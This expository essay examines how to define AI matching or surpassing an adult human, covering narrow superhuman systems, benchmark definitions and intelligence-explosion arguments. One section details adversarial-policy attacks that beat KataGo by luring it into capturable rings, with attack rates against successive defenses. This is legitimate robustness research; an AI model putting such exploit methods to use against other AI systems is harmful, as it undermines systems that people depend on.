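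The owners of a simulated brain could copy it, give it a calculator or move it to a faster computer, and it may well soon become part of something superhuman. But that depends on the price of computing and on what the owners want. If the only available hardware ran the simulation at a hundredth of human speed, it would fail tasks with tight deadlines, and so would not even match an adult at every task.

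The step from matching humans to surpassing them therefore needs additional premises about machines. The combined-skills argument needs the fewest, but it works only on the stricter reading of "adult human". The arguments from borrowed programs and fast copies work on either reading, but they depend on how designers build the system and how much computing power they can afford.

### Would the extra ability be worth much?

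A machine with large leads in speed, memory and range of skills could still gain less from them than one might expect, because some tasks are hard no matter who attempts them. Sotala discusses an objection of this kind from Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher. Lawrence argues that uncertainty builds up quickly the further ahead one predicts, and that reducing it takes exponentially more computation, so beyond some point more computing power does not help. Since good decisions depend on predictions, this would also limit how intelligent anything can be.

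Weather forecasters, for example, start from a limited number of measurements, and any small error in them grows as the forecast runs on. If the error doubled every three days (again an invented figure), measurements a thousand times more precise would extend a useful forecast by only about ten doublings, or 30 days. Human affairs may be even harder to predict. Sotala cites Philip Tetlock's long study of expert predictions, in which highly educated specialists were no better at long-range political forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. Daniel Kahneman and Klein took this consistent failure as a sign that such forecasting is impossible.

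Sotala accepts that such limits exist but sees no reason to think people are close to them. His main evidence comes from Tetlock's later forecasting tournament, the Good Judgment Project, which asked volunteers questions such as whether Greece would still be in the European Union by a given date. The project scored their forecasts from 0 (perfect) to 2, where always guessing 50% earns 0.5. At the end of the first year, the best participants, the "superforecasters", averaged 0.25 and the others 0.37. A year later, the superforecasters scored 0.07. They were also more accurate 300 days ahead than the other participants were 100 days ahead, although most questions were outside their expertise.

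In the first year, teams did 0.05 to 0.10 points better than individuals with similar training. Team members still had to read much of the same material separately and share their conclusions in writing. Sotala suggests that an AI could follow several lines of inquiry at once and combine them with less effort.

He also argues that biology has constrained human intelligence. The birth canal restricts the size of the head, brains use a great deal of energy, and neurons send signals slowly. It would be a strange coincidence if more intelligence stopped bringing benefits exactly where these constraints happened to stop human evolution. He finds no sign of such a point, at least within the human range. In a long-running American study of exceptionally talented people, 32% of the top quarter earned doctorates, compared with 20% of the bottom quarter and about 1% of the general population.

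The forecasting results are the stronger part of this reply because they measure accuracy directly. Doctorates are a less reliable guide because they also depend on money, encouragement and what people want to do with their lives. All of the evidence comes from humans, and the forecasting questions were settled within months or a few years. The results show that most people predict less well than the best forecasters, but any estimate of how far a machine could surpass the best is an extrapolation.

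Sotala does not expect any AI to make a plan that foresees every contingency. He compares it to an expert at a board game, who cannot work out a winning strategy from the first move but still beats a novice by adapting as the game develops. If he is right, a machine's largest leads over humans would probably come in work such as mathematics and programming, where it can practise and check its results without waiting for events in the outside world. It might do no better than an adult who reads the news at predicting who will govern a country in 30 years.

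## Why does superhuman performance at one task not count?

Machines have beaten people at single tasks for decades, sometimes by enormous margins. None of these wins meets the parity definition, because a lead on one task cannot make up for a shortfall on another. Outperforming every human in one or a few domains, without general competence, is called narrow superhuman performance.

### Four narrow machines

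A person takes about a minute to multiply two four-digit numbers on paper and may make a mistake. A pocket calculator gives the answer instantly. But it cannot work out how much paint a room needs, because a person has to decide which lengths to measure and multiply, and whether to subtract the windows.

Deep Blue, a chess computer, had a much smaller lead over people. In May 1997 it beat Garry Kasparov, the reigning world champion, 3.5–2.5, with two wins, one loss and three draws. It had lost a match to him 4–2 the year before. It evaluated 200 million positions per second, according to IBM's company history page *Deep Blue*.

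Grandmasters helped write the rules that chess programs of this kind used to judge positions. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) note in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that nobody could apply such programs to other problems without significant human effort. IBM credits Deep Blue with later advances in financial modeling and drug research, but engineers, not the machine, applied its methods to those problems.

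AlphaZero, from the AI company DeepMind, started with only the rules of a game, played random moves at first, and improved by playing against itself. Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), and tested it in 100-game matches against the best earlier programs.

| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
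| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero (after three days' training) | 60 | 0 | 40 |

AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training, although it used thousands of specialized processors. In a longer match, Scientific American reported, it won 155 of 1,000 games against Stockfish and lost six. The claim that AlphaZero is superhuman rests on an indirect comparison, because it beat programs that were already better than people.

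The name AlphaZero can refer either to an algorithm that can learn three games or to a trained copy that plays only one. *Learning to Play* (2026) presents AlphaZero as the first program to show that a game-player can be both general and strong, and Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, call it "a single system". But according to the 2017 paper, the researchers trained a separate copy for each game. A trained copy takes in a board position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result, so it has no way to receive a question about a contract.

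AlphaFold, also from DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its chemical units. Finding one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In 2020 AlphaFold entered CASP14, a blind test that uses newly solved, unpublished structures. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a median error of 0.96 ångströms in the position of the protein's backbone, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. (A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.) AlphaFold's accuracy was competitive with laboratory results in most cases.

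AlphaFold predicts the positions of a protein's atoms and estimates how reliable those predictions are. It does not propose a drug or explain a disease. It also has gaps close to its own task. For example, it placed the atoms around one zinc-binding site correctly, but it does not explicitly predict the zinc.

Protein prediction also raises an odd problem for the parity definition. Nobody can work out the shape of a large protein by thought alone. If the task is prediction without a computer or a laboratory, it falls outside T, the set of tasks that an adult can perform, and AlphaFold's main achievement does not count toward parity.

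### How superhuman Go programs lose to weak play

A machine can also fall short of people within its own domain. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for weaknesses in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it.

Programs like KataGo normally learn by playing against themselves, but the adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could use KataGo's neural network to evaluate any position, but had no access to the network's internal settings. Its training took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

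The adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its own chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often revises that estimate only one move before the capture. With 4,096 steps of search before each move, which makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players, it still lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. With ten million steps, which would take over an hour per move on good home hardware, it lost 72% of 50 games.

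The adversary plays Go so poorly that human amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its strategy by studying its games, and then won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo program without a computer's help. He even won after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would be virtually certain to beat anyone.

KataGo's developers responded by adding ring positions to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested that defense and two of their own in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). In one, an attacker and a defender took turns improving over nine rounds. In the other, the researchers built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's design caused the weakness. They then trained new attackers against each defense.

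| Defense | Attack | Search steps per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions (December 2023 version) | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions (December 2023 version) | "Gift" attack, which does not use a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on ring positions (May 2024 version) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
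| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Attacker trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| New type of network | New ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

Each improved version of KataGo could beat the attacks it had trained against, and new attacks were harder to find. But Tseng and colleagues always found one that worked, often using a small fraction of the computing power used to train the defender. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring, which people easily learn to counter.

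In the notation used earlier, "beat this adversary at Go" is a task t with a negative margin, because amateurs can do it and KataGo usually cannot. If T includes that task, KataGo fails to match an adult even within Go. If T instead treats Go as a single task, scored by average results against ordinary opponents, KataGo is far above every human.

The comparison is somewhat unfair because the adversary trained against a copy of KataGo that could not learn, whereas a person who lost a ring of stones would watch for the trick in the next game. People may also have similar blind spots that no one has found, since nobody can freeze a human player and train a program against them for weeks. Still, a human would avoid these blunders, and the parity definition has to take them into account.

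### Savants and narrow superintelligence

Writers disagree about whether to call a machine superintelligent if it outperforms people at only one task. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, attribute to Bostrom the idea of a "domain-specific" superintelligence, a system that vastly surpasses people in particular domains but is useless outside them. Their examples are Deep Blue and AlphaZero. Deep Blue is a doubtful example even by this definition, since it won its six-game match by only one point.

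John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, uses the word "savant" in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* for any computing system that greatly exceeds human performance in only one or a few domains, from a pocket calculator to a protein-folding predictor. He rejects "narrow superintelligence" because it is wordier and corrupts the established meaning of "superintelligence", which he takes from Bostrom and from the mathematician I. J. Good.

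The broader usage also appears in corporate announcements. In June 2025, Microsoft published *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, about MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses difficult cases. The system has a language model play several doctors with different jobs, such as proposing diagnoses, choosing tests and keeping costs down.

Microsoft's researchers built the test from 304 cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case began with a short description of a patient. The system, or a human physician, could then ask questions and order diagnostic tests, each of which had a price. A second AI model with access to the full case file released only the information requested. The researchers compared the final diagnosis with the published one.

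MAI-DxO, using OpenAI's o3 model at its most accurate setting, diagnosed 85.5% of cases correctly. A group of 21 practicing physicians from the United States and Britain averaged 20%. A cheaper setting reached about 80%, with testing costs roughly a fifth lower than the physicians'.

However, the physicians could not consult colleagues, textbooks, search engines or AI tools. They were also generalists, who would normally refer a baffling patient to a specialist, and the journal picks its cases partly because they are baffling. The correct answers were known only because other doctors, helped by laboratories and colleagues, had eventually diagnosed the patients. So the result shows a large lead over generalists working alone from memory, but not over the best specialist or a hospital team.

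Diagnosis from a written case is also only part of medicine. Doctors have to examine patients, notice when they are hiding something, and persuade them to take their pills. Microsoft's title describes only a path to superintelligence, but it implies that a system can be superintelligent in a single profession.

There is a reasonable case for calling a system superintelligent when it far outperforms humans in one important field. Such a system can change many people's lives, and the term "narrow AI" does not distinguish it from a spam filter. Erler and Müller discuss proposals for an AI adviser that would be better informed about moral questions than any human expert. Such an adviser could have momentous effects even if it could do nothing else. Adding a qualifier such as "medical" or "domain-specific" makes it clear that the claim is limited.

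If beating humans at one task were enough, a pocket calculator would be an arithmetic superintelligence. Pocket calculators cost a few dollars and have been on sale for half a century, so readers couldn't infer from a word that covers them whether a system is new, powerful or worth worrying about. Qualifiers also tend to drop out in headlines and conversation, leaving "superintelligence" where the writer meant "medical superintelligence". "Superhuman at diagnosis" therefore seems the better phrase. It gives readers the same information and is less likely to mislead them, provided that the writer says which humans took part in the comparison.

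### Could many narrow systems together match an adult?

Suppose a company collects narrow systems until it has one for every cognitive task. No single system meets the parity definition, but the collection might. If aᵢ(t) is the score of system i on task t, the score of the collection is the best score that any member achieves:

a(t) = max(a₁(t), a₂(t), …, aₙ(t)).

The collection matches the adult if, for every task in T, at least one member does as well as the adult. Adding a member never lowers the collection's score by this measure, so in principle enough narrow systems would pass.

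The formula assumes that something always picks the right program from the collection, and picking is itself a cognitive task. For example, a daughter arranging care for her elderly father has to understand his diagnosis, compare prices, read a contract and find out what he wants, and each answer affects the others. A medical program and a legal program could each give an excellent answer to the wrong question. If the job has 20 steps and the collection sends each step to the right program 95% of the time, it sends all 20 to the right program in only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of attempts.

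A person could do the sorting instead. Erler and Müller imagine people consulting several AI advisers and weighing their answers, much as they now do with human experts. But then the person is part of the system, and the test becomes trivial. Sotos gives the example of a human working with a savant, who together perform at least as well as a human in every domain and far better in two. Under the parity definition, an accountant with a calculator would be superintelligent. A definition that allows collections must therefore exclude people from them.

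New tasks are another difficulty. An adult can learn a board game that came out yesterday, but a collection of finished programs won't include one that plays it. Some kinds of work also provide little training data. The head of a company makes decisions that depend on its staff, its rivals and the state of the economy. A specialized program usually needs an enormous number of examples, and there are too few company heads, in circumstances too different, to supply them.

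The engineer Eric Drexler offered a way around part of this problem in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He argued that advanced AI could be a large and growing collection of services rather than one general agent with its own goals. Each service would do a limited job, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, and some would develop new services. The collection would be general because it could produce a system for almost any task someone asked for, even though no single service could do everything.

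Whether Drexler's collection matches an adult depends partly on how quickly it can produce a new service. If it takes a week to build a program for a board game invented yesterday, the collection fails a task that allows an adult one hour to learn the game. If it takes a minute, the collection may learn faster than any person. At that speed, it would be hard to distinguish the collection from a single general system with many parts.

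AI Impacts' definition of "superhuman" also lets several systems share the work. It sets a level of performance but doesn't assume how people will build or organize the systems. Drexler's proposal is about that organization and sets no required level of performance. The two are compatible, since a comprehensive set of services could satisfy AI Impacts' definition.

An arrangement like Drexler's might not last. Erler and Müller note that some people would expect general AI to follow soon after highly capable narrow systems. They leave open whether a stable world of narrow systems is possible.

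### Danger without general intelligence

Sotos thinks attention to superintelligence distracts from a nearer threat. He separates the "central system" that makes decisions from the "peripheral systems" that act on the world, such as weapons, laboratories or a police force. He observes that Stalin's brain was not superintelligent but was connected to a state security apparatus that killed a million people in 1937 and 1938. A malicious person with savant software could be just as dangerous if the peripheral system were powerful enough. Sotos worries most about biotechnology.

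He supports this with a simple model. Suppose N people are each able to end civilization, and each has a probability P of doing so in any given year. The median time that civilization survives is then

L = ln 0.5 ÷ (N × ln(1 − P)) years.

With 3,000 such people and a probability of one in a million each, L is 231 years. A superintelligence with the same probability adds one to the count and shortens L by 28 days. If there are already 30,000 such people, it shortens L by less than seven hours.

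These results depend heavily on the assumption that the superintelligence is no more likely to end civilization than a single biologist is. Sotos also considers a machine with a 5% chance of ending civilization each year, which he equates to 50,000 extra people. Adding them to the original 3,000 would cut the median from 231 years to about 13. He answers that a world with 50,000 such people is nearer and more probable than software that wants to kill everyone, but this is a forecast that the formula does not support.

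Sotos also argues that highly capable biotechnology software must come before superintelligence, because a superintelligence has to excel in "all domains of interest". But Bostrom's definition, which Sotos quotes earlier in the essay, covers only "virtually all" domains, so biotechnology could be an exception. Under the parity definition, a system would have to match the leading biologists if the bar is the best adult at each task, but it could acquire that skill at the same time as its others.

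If Sotos is right about the danger, a government that regulated only systems meeting a definition of superintelligence would act too late or miss the most dangerous software altogether. That is a reason to regulate some narrow systems, but not to call them superintelligent, because something can be dangerous without being intelligent. Sotos's own examples of things that can destroy a civilization include an asteroid.

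## Which human, which tasks and which conditions set the bar?

"Adult human" can refer to a typical adult, a well-educated adult, a skilled professional, the best living person at each task, or even a large team of experts. The choice can change whether a machine counts as superintelligent, even if its scores stay the same. The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 100.

| Task | Machine | Typical adult | Well-educated adult | Skilled professional | Best living person | Expert team |
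|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a household budget | 98 | 80 | 90 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Summarizing a news report | 88 | 60 | 85 | 90 | 96 | 97 |
| Drafting a will | 60 | 10 | 25 | 80 | 95 | 97 |
| Reading a chest X-ray | 70 | 5 | 10 | 85 | 96 | 98 |
| Playing a new board game after an hour's practice | 75 | 50 | 60 | 72 | 95 | 96 |
| Machine's smallest margin | | +18 | +3 | −20 | −35 | −37 |

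The parity definition requires the smallest margin to be zero or more, so this machine is superintelligent if the bar is a typical or well-educated adult, but not if the bar is any of the other three. The professional column uses a lawyer for the will and a radiologist for the X-ray. If the bar were instead one radiologist who did all five tasks, and did the other four as well as an ordinary educated adult, the machine would still fail, but only because of the X-ray.

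In 2022, 37% of American adults aged 25 and over had at least a bachelor's degree and 9% had not finished high school, according to census figures in *Have We Reached AGI?* (2024). Defining "well-educated" as having a bachelor's degree would therefore exclude almost two-thirds of these adults. Burnell and colleagues propose a broader group, a demographically representative sample of adults with at least a high-school education or its equivalent. They want to capture the full range of human ability, but also the skills that people usually develop only in adulthood and through schooling.

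Burnell and colleagues rank a system against that sample on each of ten mental faculties, such as attention, reasoning and social cognition. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample. They considered requiring a system to match the sample's highest score instead, but the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to estimate. One unusually gifted volunteer can raise it, and a sample of a few thousand people is unlikely to include a world chess champion. To use the best living person as the bar, an evaluator would have to find that person separately for each task.

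Using a team as the bar changes the list of tasks as well as the scores. No single adult can design an airliner, so that task belongs to T, the set of tasks the reference human can perform, only if the reference is a team. Genewein and colleagues use large groups of experts as the bar for artificial superintelligence. They count the best result such a group could achieve, whether through one gifted member or a subgroup of the ideal size, so a team can never score lower than its best member.

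### Percentiles of skilled adults

"Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a widely cited scheme, compares a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. For example, it would measure a system's English writing only against that of people who are literate and fluent in English.

| Level | Name | Performance required |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | None (for example, calculator software) |
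| 1 | Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human |
| 2 | Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3 | Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4 | Exceptional ("Virtuoso" in an earlier version) | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5 | Superhuman | Better than all humans |

Each level has a narrow and a general version. A narrow system does one or more clearly defined tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. AlphaFold is a narrow system at Level 5 because it predicts protein structures better than the world's top scientists. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT a Level 1 general system. They judged it Competent at short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy. No general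 system had reached Level 2 by then.

Morris and colleagues rate a general system by the minimum level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, so a system rated Competent may be superhuman at a few of them. They decline to say how many tasks count as "most". They expect a very high percentage but probably not 100%, because individual people are generally intelligent despite being inconsistent across tasks. The parity definition does require 100%. Morris and colleagues also don't supply a set of tasks. They recommend a test to which testers keep adding tasks, because nobody can list everything a general intelligence could do.

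Comparing systems only with skilled adults makes Level 2 harder to reach than "Competent" suggests. For reading X-rays, the 50th percentile is roughly the median radiologist, not the median adult. The machine in the example scores 70 on X-rays, far above the typical adult's 5, but it would not be Competent at the task if the median radiologist scored 85. Genewein and colleagues say that AGI as they define it, which performs at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, corresponds to Morris and colleagues' "Competent AGI". The two definitions set the same bar for tasks that nearly every adult can do, such as summarizing a news report, but very different bars for specialist tasks, unless "median human" also means the median person with the skill.

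Morris and colleagues do not always follow their own rule either. They rate DALL-E 2, an image generator, as Expert (Level 3) because its pictures are better than most people can draw. But Level 3 requires a system to outperform 90% of skilled illustrators, not most people. Morris and colleagues add that DALL-E 2 may be only Competent in practice, because most users cannot write the instructions that produce its best pictures.

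### Ten abilities of a well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and colleagues published in October 2025, defines AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and as skilled as that of a well-educated adult. This is close to the parity definition of superintelligence, although Hendrycks and colleagues use that word in Bostrom's much stricter sense.

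Their test relies on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of test results. Psychologists looked for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well, and treated each group as evidence of a shared ability. The theory divides a few broad abilities into many narrower ones, and it has shaped most major intelligence tests since about 2000.

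Hendrycks and colleagues score ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total, and divide each ability's points among narrower skills. Mathematics, for example, has 2% each for arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus. Evaluators receive task descriptions with a few examples rather than a fixed set of questions, and they grade a system by hand or with the best tests available. This makes it harder for a company to train its system on the answers, but two evaluators may arrive at different totals.

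| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

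In *A Definition of AGI*, GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics but none for storing new memories. The memory tasks include recalling an address the user mentioned earlier in the day and summarizing the ending of a draft novel from the day before. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero out of four for avoiding invented facts, and their only retrieval points were for producing ideas and words fluently. In August 2026, the paper's website still showed only these two models, so its scores are an outdated guide to the best current systems.

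A score of 100% represents someone "highly proficient" who has mastered everything on the test. The sample questions cover the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of contrapposto (a standing pose with the weight on one leg) in ancient sculpture. Few college graduates could answer all three. Burnell and colleagues cite this test among existing tests of progress toward AGI, which they say lack robust comparisons with human performance. An ordinary graduate might score well below 100%, so a machine could match a real well-educated adult before it passed the test.

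The total is also an average, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a high average can hide a crippling weakness. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) rescores both models using a measure of coherence instead of the simple average.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) grades several definitions of AGI. It credits this one with specifying its reference human precisely, but objects that it doesn't say whether performing well when prompted is enough. Intelligence tests give people tasks and measure how well they do them. A well-educated adult can also notice a leaking roof and call a builder without being asked. A system could earn full marks for answering questions without ever doing anything like that.

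### Two stricter bars from surveys

AI Impacts surveys machine-learning researchers about when they expect "high-level machine intelligence", which it defines as the point when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks respondents to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as eligibility for jury duty, and to consider whether such machines are feasible, not whether anyone has adopted them.

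The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts and people with strong forecasting records, set a different bar in its 2026 survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. It counts a system as AGI only if it is better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In a town with 100 accountants, the system would have to do better work than about 90 of them, and it would have to meet the same standard in law, translation, teaching and every other such occupation.

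A machine might meet one of these standards and fail the other. If it outperformed 95% of lawyers but charged $10,000 for a simple will, it would pass the institute's bar for law but fail AI Impacts' requirement to be cheaper. A machine that could do every desk job but could not lay bricks would likewise pass the institute's overall bar and fail AI Impacts'. The institute's bar also applies to occupations, while AI Impacts' applies to tasks. An accountant answers emails, reconciles accounts and calms worried clients. A system that was poor at calming clients might still be the better accountant overall, but that weakness would count against it under the parity definition.

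Both standards are higher in most respects than the parity definition set at a typical adult, because they require more than matching people. A machine could therefore be superintelligent in the parity sense years before it reached what AI Impacts calls "high-level" intelligence. The parity definition is broader than the institute's in one way, because it includes cognitive tasks that nobody does for a living, such as learning a friend's favorite card game.

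### Time, cost and tools

Evaluators who agree on the reference human may still disagree about how much time to allow. Suppose a machine writes a market report in one minute that scores 70 points, and it cannot improve the report afterwards. A person's report scores 40 points after an hour and 85 after a week. The machine is ahead if the time limit is an hour but behind if it is a week. A parity definition therefore needs either a time limit for each task or a rule that the machine must match the person at every time limit.

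The definition also needs a rule for speed. Burnell and colleagues leave speed out of their ten faculties because it depends partly on the hardware and the network connection, but they recommend measuring it everywhere. They point out that a system that books a flight in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours. Hendrycks and colleagues include speed among their ten abilities. GPT-5 earned points for reading, writing and doing simple sums quickly, but not for tasks that involved images or sound. It also often takes a long time to answer in its "thinking" mode. Under this scheme, a system that thinks for longer may gain points for reasoning but lose them for speed.

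The parity definition does not mention cost. If it included a price limit, the same system could fail one year and pass a few years later without improving, because the cost of computing falls quickly. Some definitions use earnings instead. Hendrycks and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft considered defining AGI as AI that can earn $100 billion in profit. They reject this because the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

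Tools make it unclear what is being compared with the human. AI companies rarely sell a model by itself. They add instructions, a search engine, a code interpreter and other software. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, partly because outsiders often cannot separate its components. They acknowledge that a model then seems to become more intelligent when somebody improves the software around it, as though a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

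Hendrycks and colleagues give less credit for tool use. They call web search a "contortion" when a system uses it to make up for unreliable memory, because search does not give the system a lasting record of its own experiences. A system that looks up every fact might therefore match an adult who could also search under Burnell and colleagues' scheme, but still have a serious weakness under Hendrycks and colleagues'.

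The software used to run a model can greatly change its score. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system explores unfamiliar puzzle environments and works out the goal. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the organizers' neutral software. The higher score came from an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

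The neutral software is fairer for comparing different companies' models, but the adapter is arguably the better choice for comparing a model with a person, because people remember their thinking from one move to the next. Neither score shows that the model matches an adult at everything. The organizers say that even a perfect score would not prove AGI, since closed puzzles lack the open-ended complexity of the real world.

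After the release, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he thought "we're there". AGI Society points out that neither named a definition, a test or a threshold. Without one, nobody can tell whether they meant AI that matches a typical adult, a good professional or something else. The claim is much easier to defend for a typical adult than for a good professional.

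### The chance to learn

A comparison also depends on how each side has prepared. Adults have decades of experience when they take a test, while a language model has been trained on most of the text its developers could collect. If that text includes the test questions, a high score may reflect memory rather than skill. Burnell and colleagues therefore want private questions that no system has seen. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rewording questions and checking whether the score falls.

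ARC-AGI-3 deals with the problem by using new environments and giving people no instructions or training. It also counts how many steps a system needs, as a measure of how quickly it learns. eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* explains the penalty for taking more steps than a person:

score = (human's steps ÷ machine's steps)².

If a person needs 10 steps and a machine needs 100, the machine scores (10 ÷ 100)², or 1%. Without the square, it would score 10%. A machine that needs fewer steps than the person gets no extra credit, so the test, like the parity definition, counts progress up to the human level but not any lead beyond it.

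Burnell and colleagues note that many current systems learn only while their developers are training them or within a single conversation, and argue that a capable system should retain new skills over time. A new employee who forgot everything each evening might do well on the first day but would be useless by the end of the month. A test that lasts an afternoon cannot show whether a system retains what it learns.

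### Where bodily skill begins

Excluding physical tasks does not fully settle which skills count. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills, but their speed tests include reacting quickly to a signal and drawing as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds. Burnell and colleagues list controlling a body or a robot as a form of output. They do not cover touch or smell in detail, but suggest that these senses could help a system designed for cooking or manufacturing.

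Morris and colleagues think physical ability makes a system more general but don't require it. They allow that a system may need a body to acquire some kinds of knowledge about the world. If so, a definition limited to cognitive tasks would still indirectly require a body, because a system without one would fail some of those tasks. But the definition wouldn't need to mention bodies, because the tasks could test whether the system has the knowledge, however it acquired it.

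### People with better technology

Human performance also improves with better tools. Suppose a doctor correctly diagnoses 70 of 100 difficult cases and a machine diagnoses 80. The next year the doctor starts using new diagnostic software and gets 85 right. The machine no longer matches the doctor, although its own performance hasn't changed. For self-driving cars, Morris and colleagues think an assisted driver may be a better comparison than an unassisted one, because most new cars already help their drivers with some tasks.

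Genewein and colleagues keep the bar fixed by limiting their expert groups to the technology of 2010. This gives everyone the same bar, but nobody can now recruit thousands of scientists who know nothing discovered since 2010, so the comparison has to be a thought experiment or an estimate based on what people had achieved by then. Researchers using a parity definition could choose a more recent date and collect human scores while that is still possible.

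Genewein and colleagues also consider letting the bar move as far as it can. In their "human obsolescence" definition, a system is superintelligent if it performs virtually as well alone as it does together with a large group of people. Let S be the system's score across a broad range of tasks when it works alone, and let S + H stand for the system and the people working together. The condition is

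score(S + H) ≈ score(S).

For example, a system that scores 90 alone and 96 with human help does not qualify, even if the people would score only 50 without it. Their help still adds six points, perhaps because they notice mistakes that the system misses. On Yudkowsky's scale, a program is "efficient" once human advice no longer improves its results. This standard extends that requirement to almost all tasks.

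If the reference human may use any tool, including the machine under test, the machine can match that human only when the human adds nothing to the machine's work. Under that rule, the parity definition becomes roughly equivalent to human obsolescence. The main differences are that Genewein and colleagues compare overall scores instead of every task separately, and use a large group instead of one adult.

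They think this bar could be much higher than their own, because people may be able to use AI to improve their abilities long after AI surpasses people working without it. They decide against using this bar, partly because its name is easy to misunderstand. Even if people could no longer improve a system's work, someone would still have to decide what work was worth doing and use the results.

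## How do other definitions of superintelligence compare?

Most published definitions of superintelligence set the bar above any individual human, and some set it above large groups of experts. Their writers had different purposes, such as arguing that machines will design better machines, making a forecast, or seeking a ban. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues trace disagreements over AGI, superintelligence and similar terms partly to differences in political, social and ethical goals. A writer's purpose often explains how high the bar is, and sometimes why the wording is vague.

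### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The oldest definition still in wide use comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who described a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Such a machine would have to outperform the cleverest person alive at every intellectual activity by a wide margin.

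Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one before 2000.

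Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, sets out the reasoning more carefully. It can also be put in symbols. Let D(x) be the intelligence of the best machine that a designer of intelligence x can design, and suppose that cleverer designers can always design cleverer machines. If people of intelligence H build a machine of intelligence M, and M is greater than H, then

D(M) > D(H) ≥ M.

The machine can design something better than anything people can design. Since people designed the machine, it can design a better machine than itself, and its successor can do the same.

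The argument fails if the machine only equals its designers, because then D(M) = D(H) and the machine can design nothing that they could not. If they have already built the best machine they can, progress stops. Good therefore needed a definition that requires the machine to surpass people, not just match them.

But he did not need the word "all", because a machine that was far better than people at designing machines and very bad at writing poetry would start the same process. The argument also doesn't guarantee an explosion. If each generation gained half as much as the one before, say 10 points, then 5, then 2.5, the total gain would never reach 20 points.

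A machine that only matches people could still set off a different process, which Chalmers calls a "speed explosion". He credits the argument to Ray Solomonoff, an AI researcher who published it in 1985, and quotes a short version that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. Suppose that computing speed doubles after every two years of design work, and that human-level AI systems take over the work. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then run twice as fast, so their next two years of work take one calendar year, and the two after that take six months. The total time is

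2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

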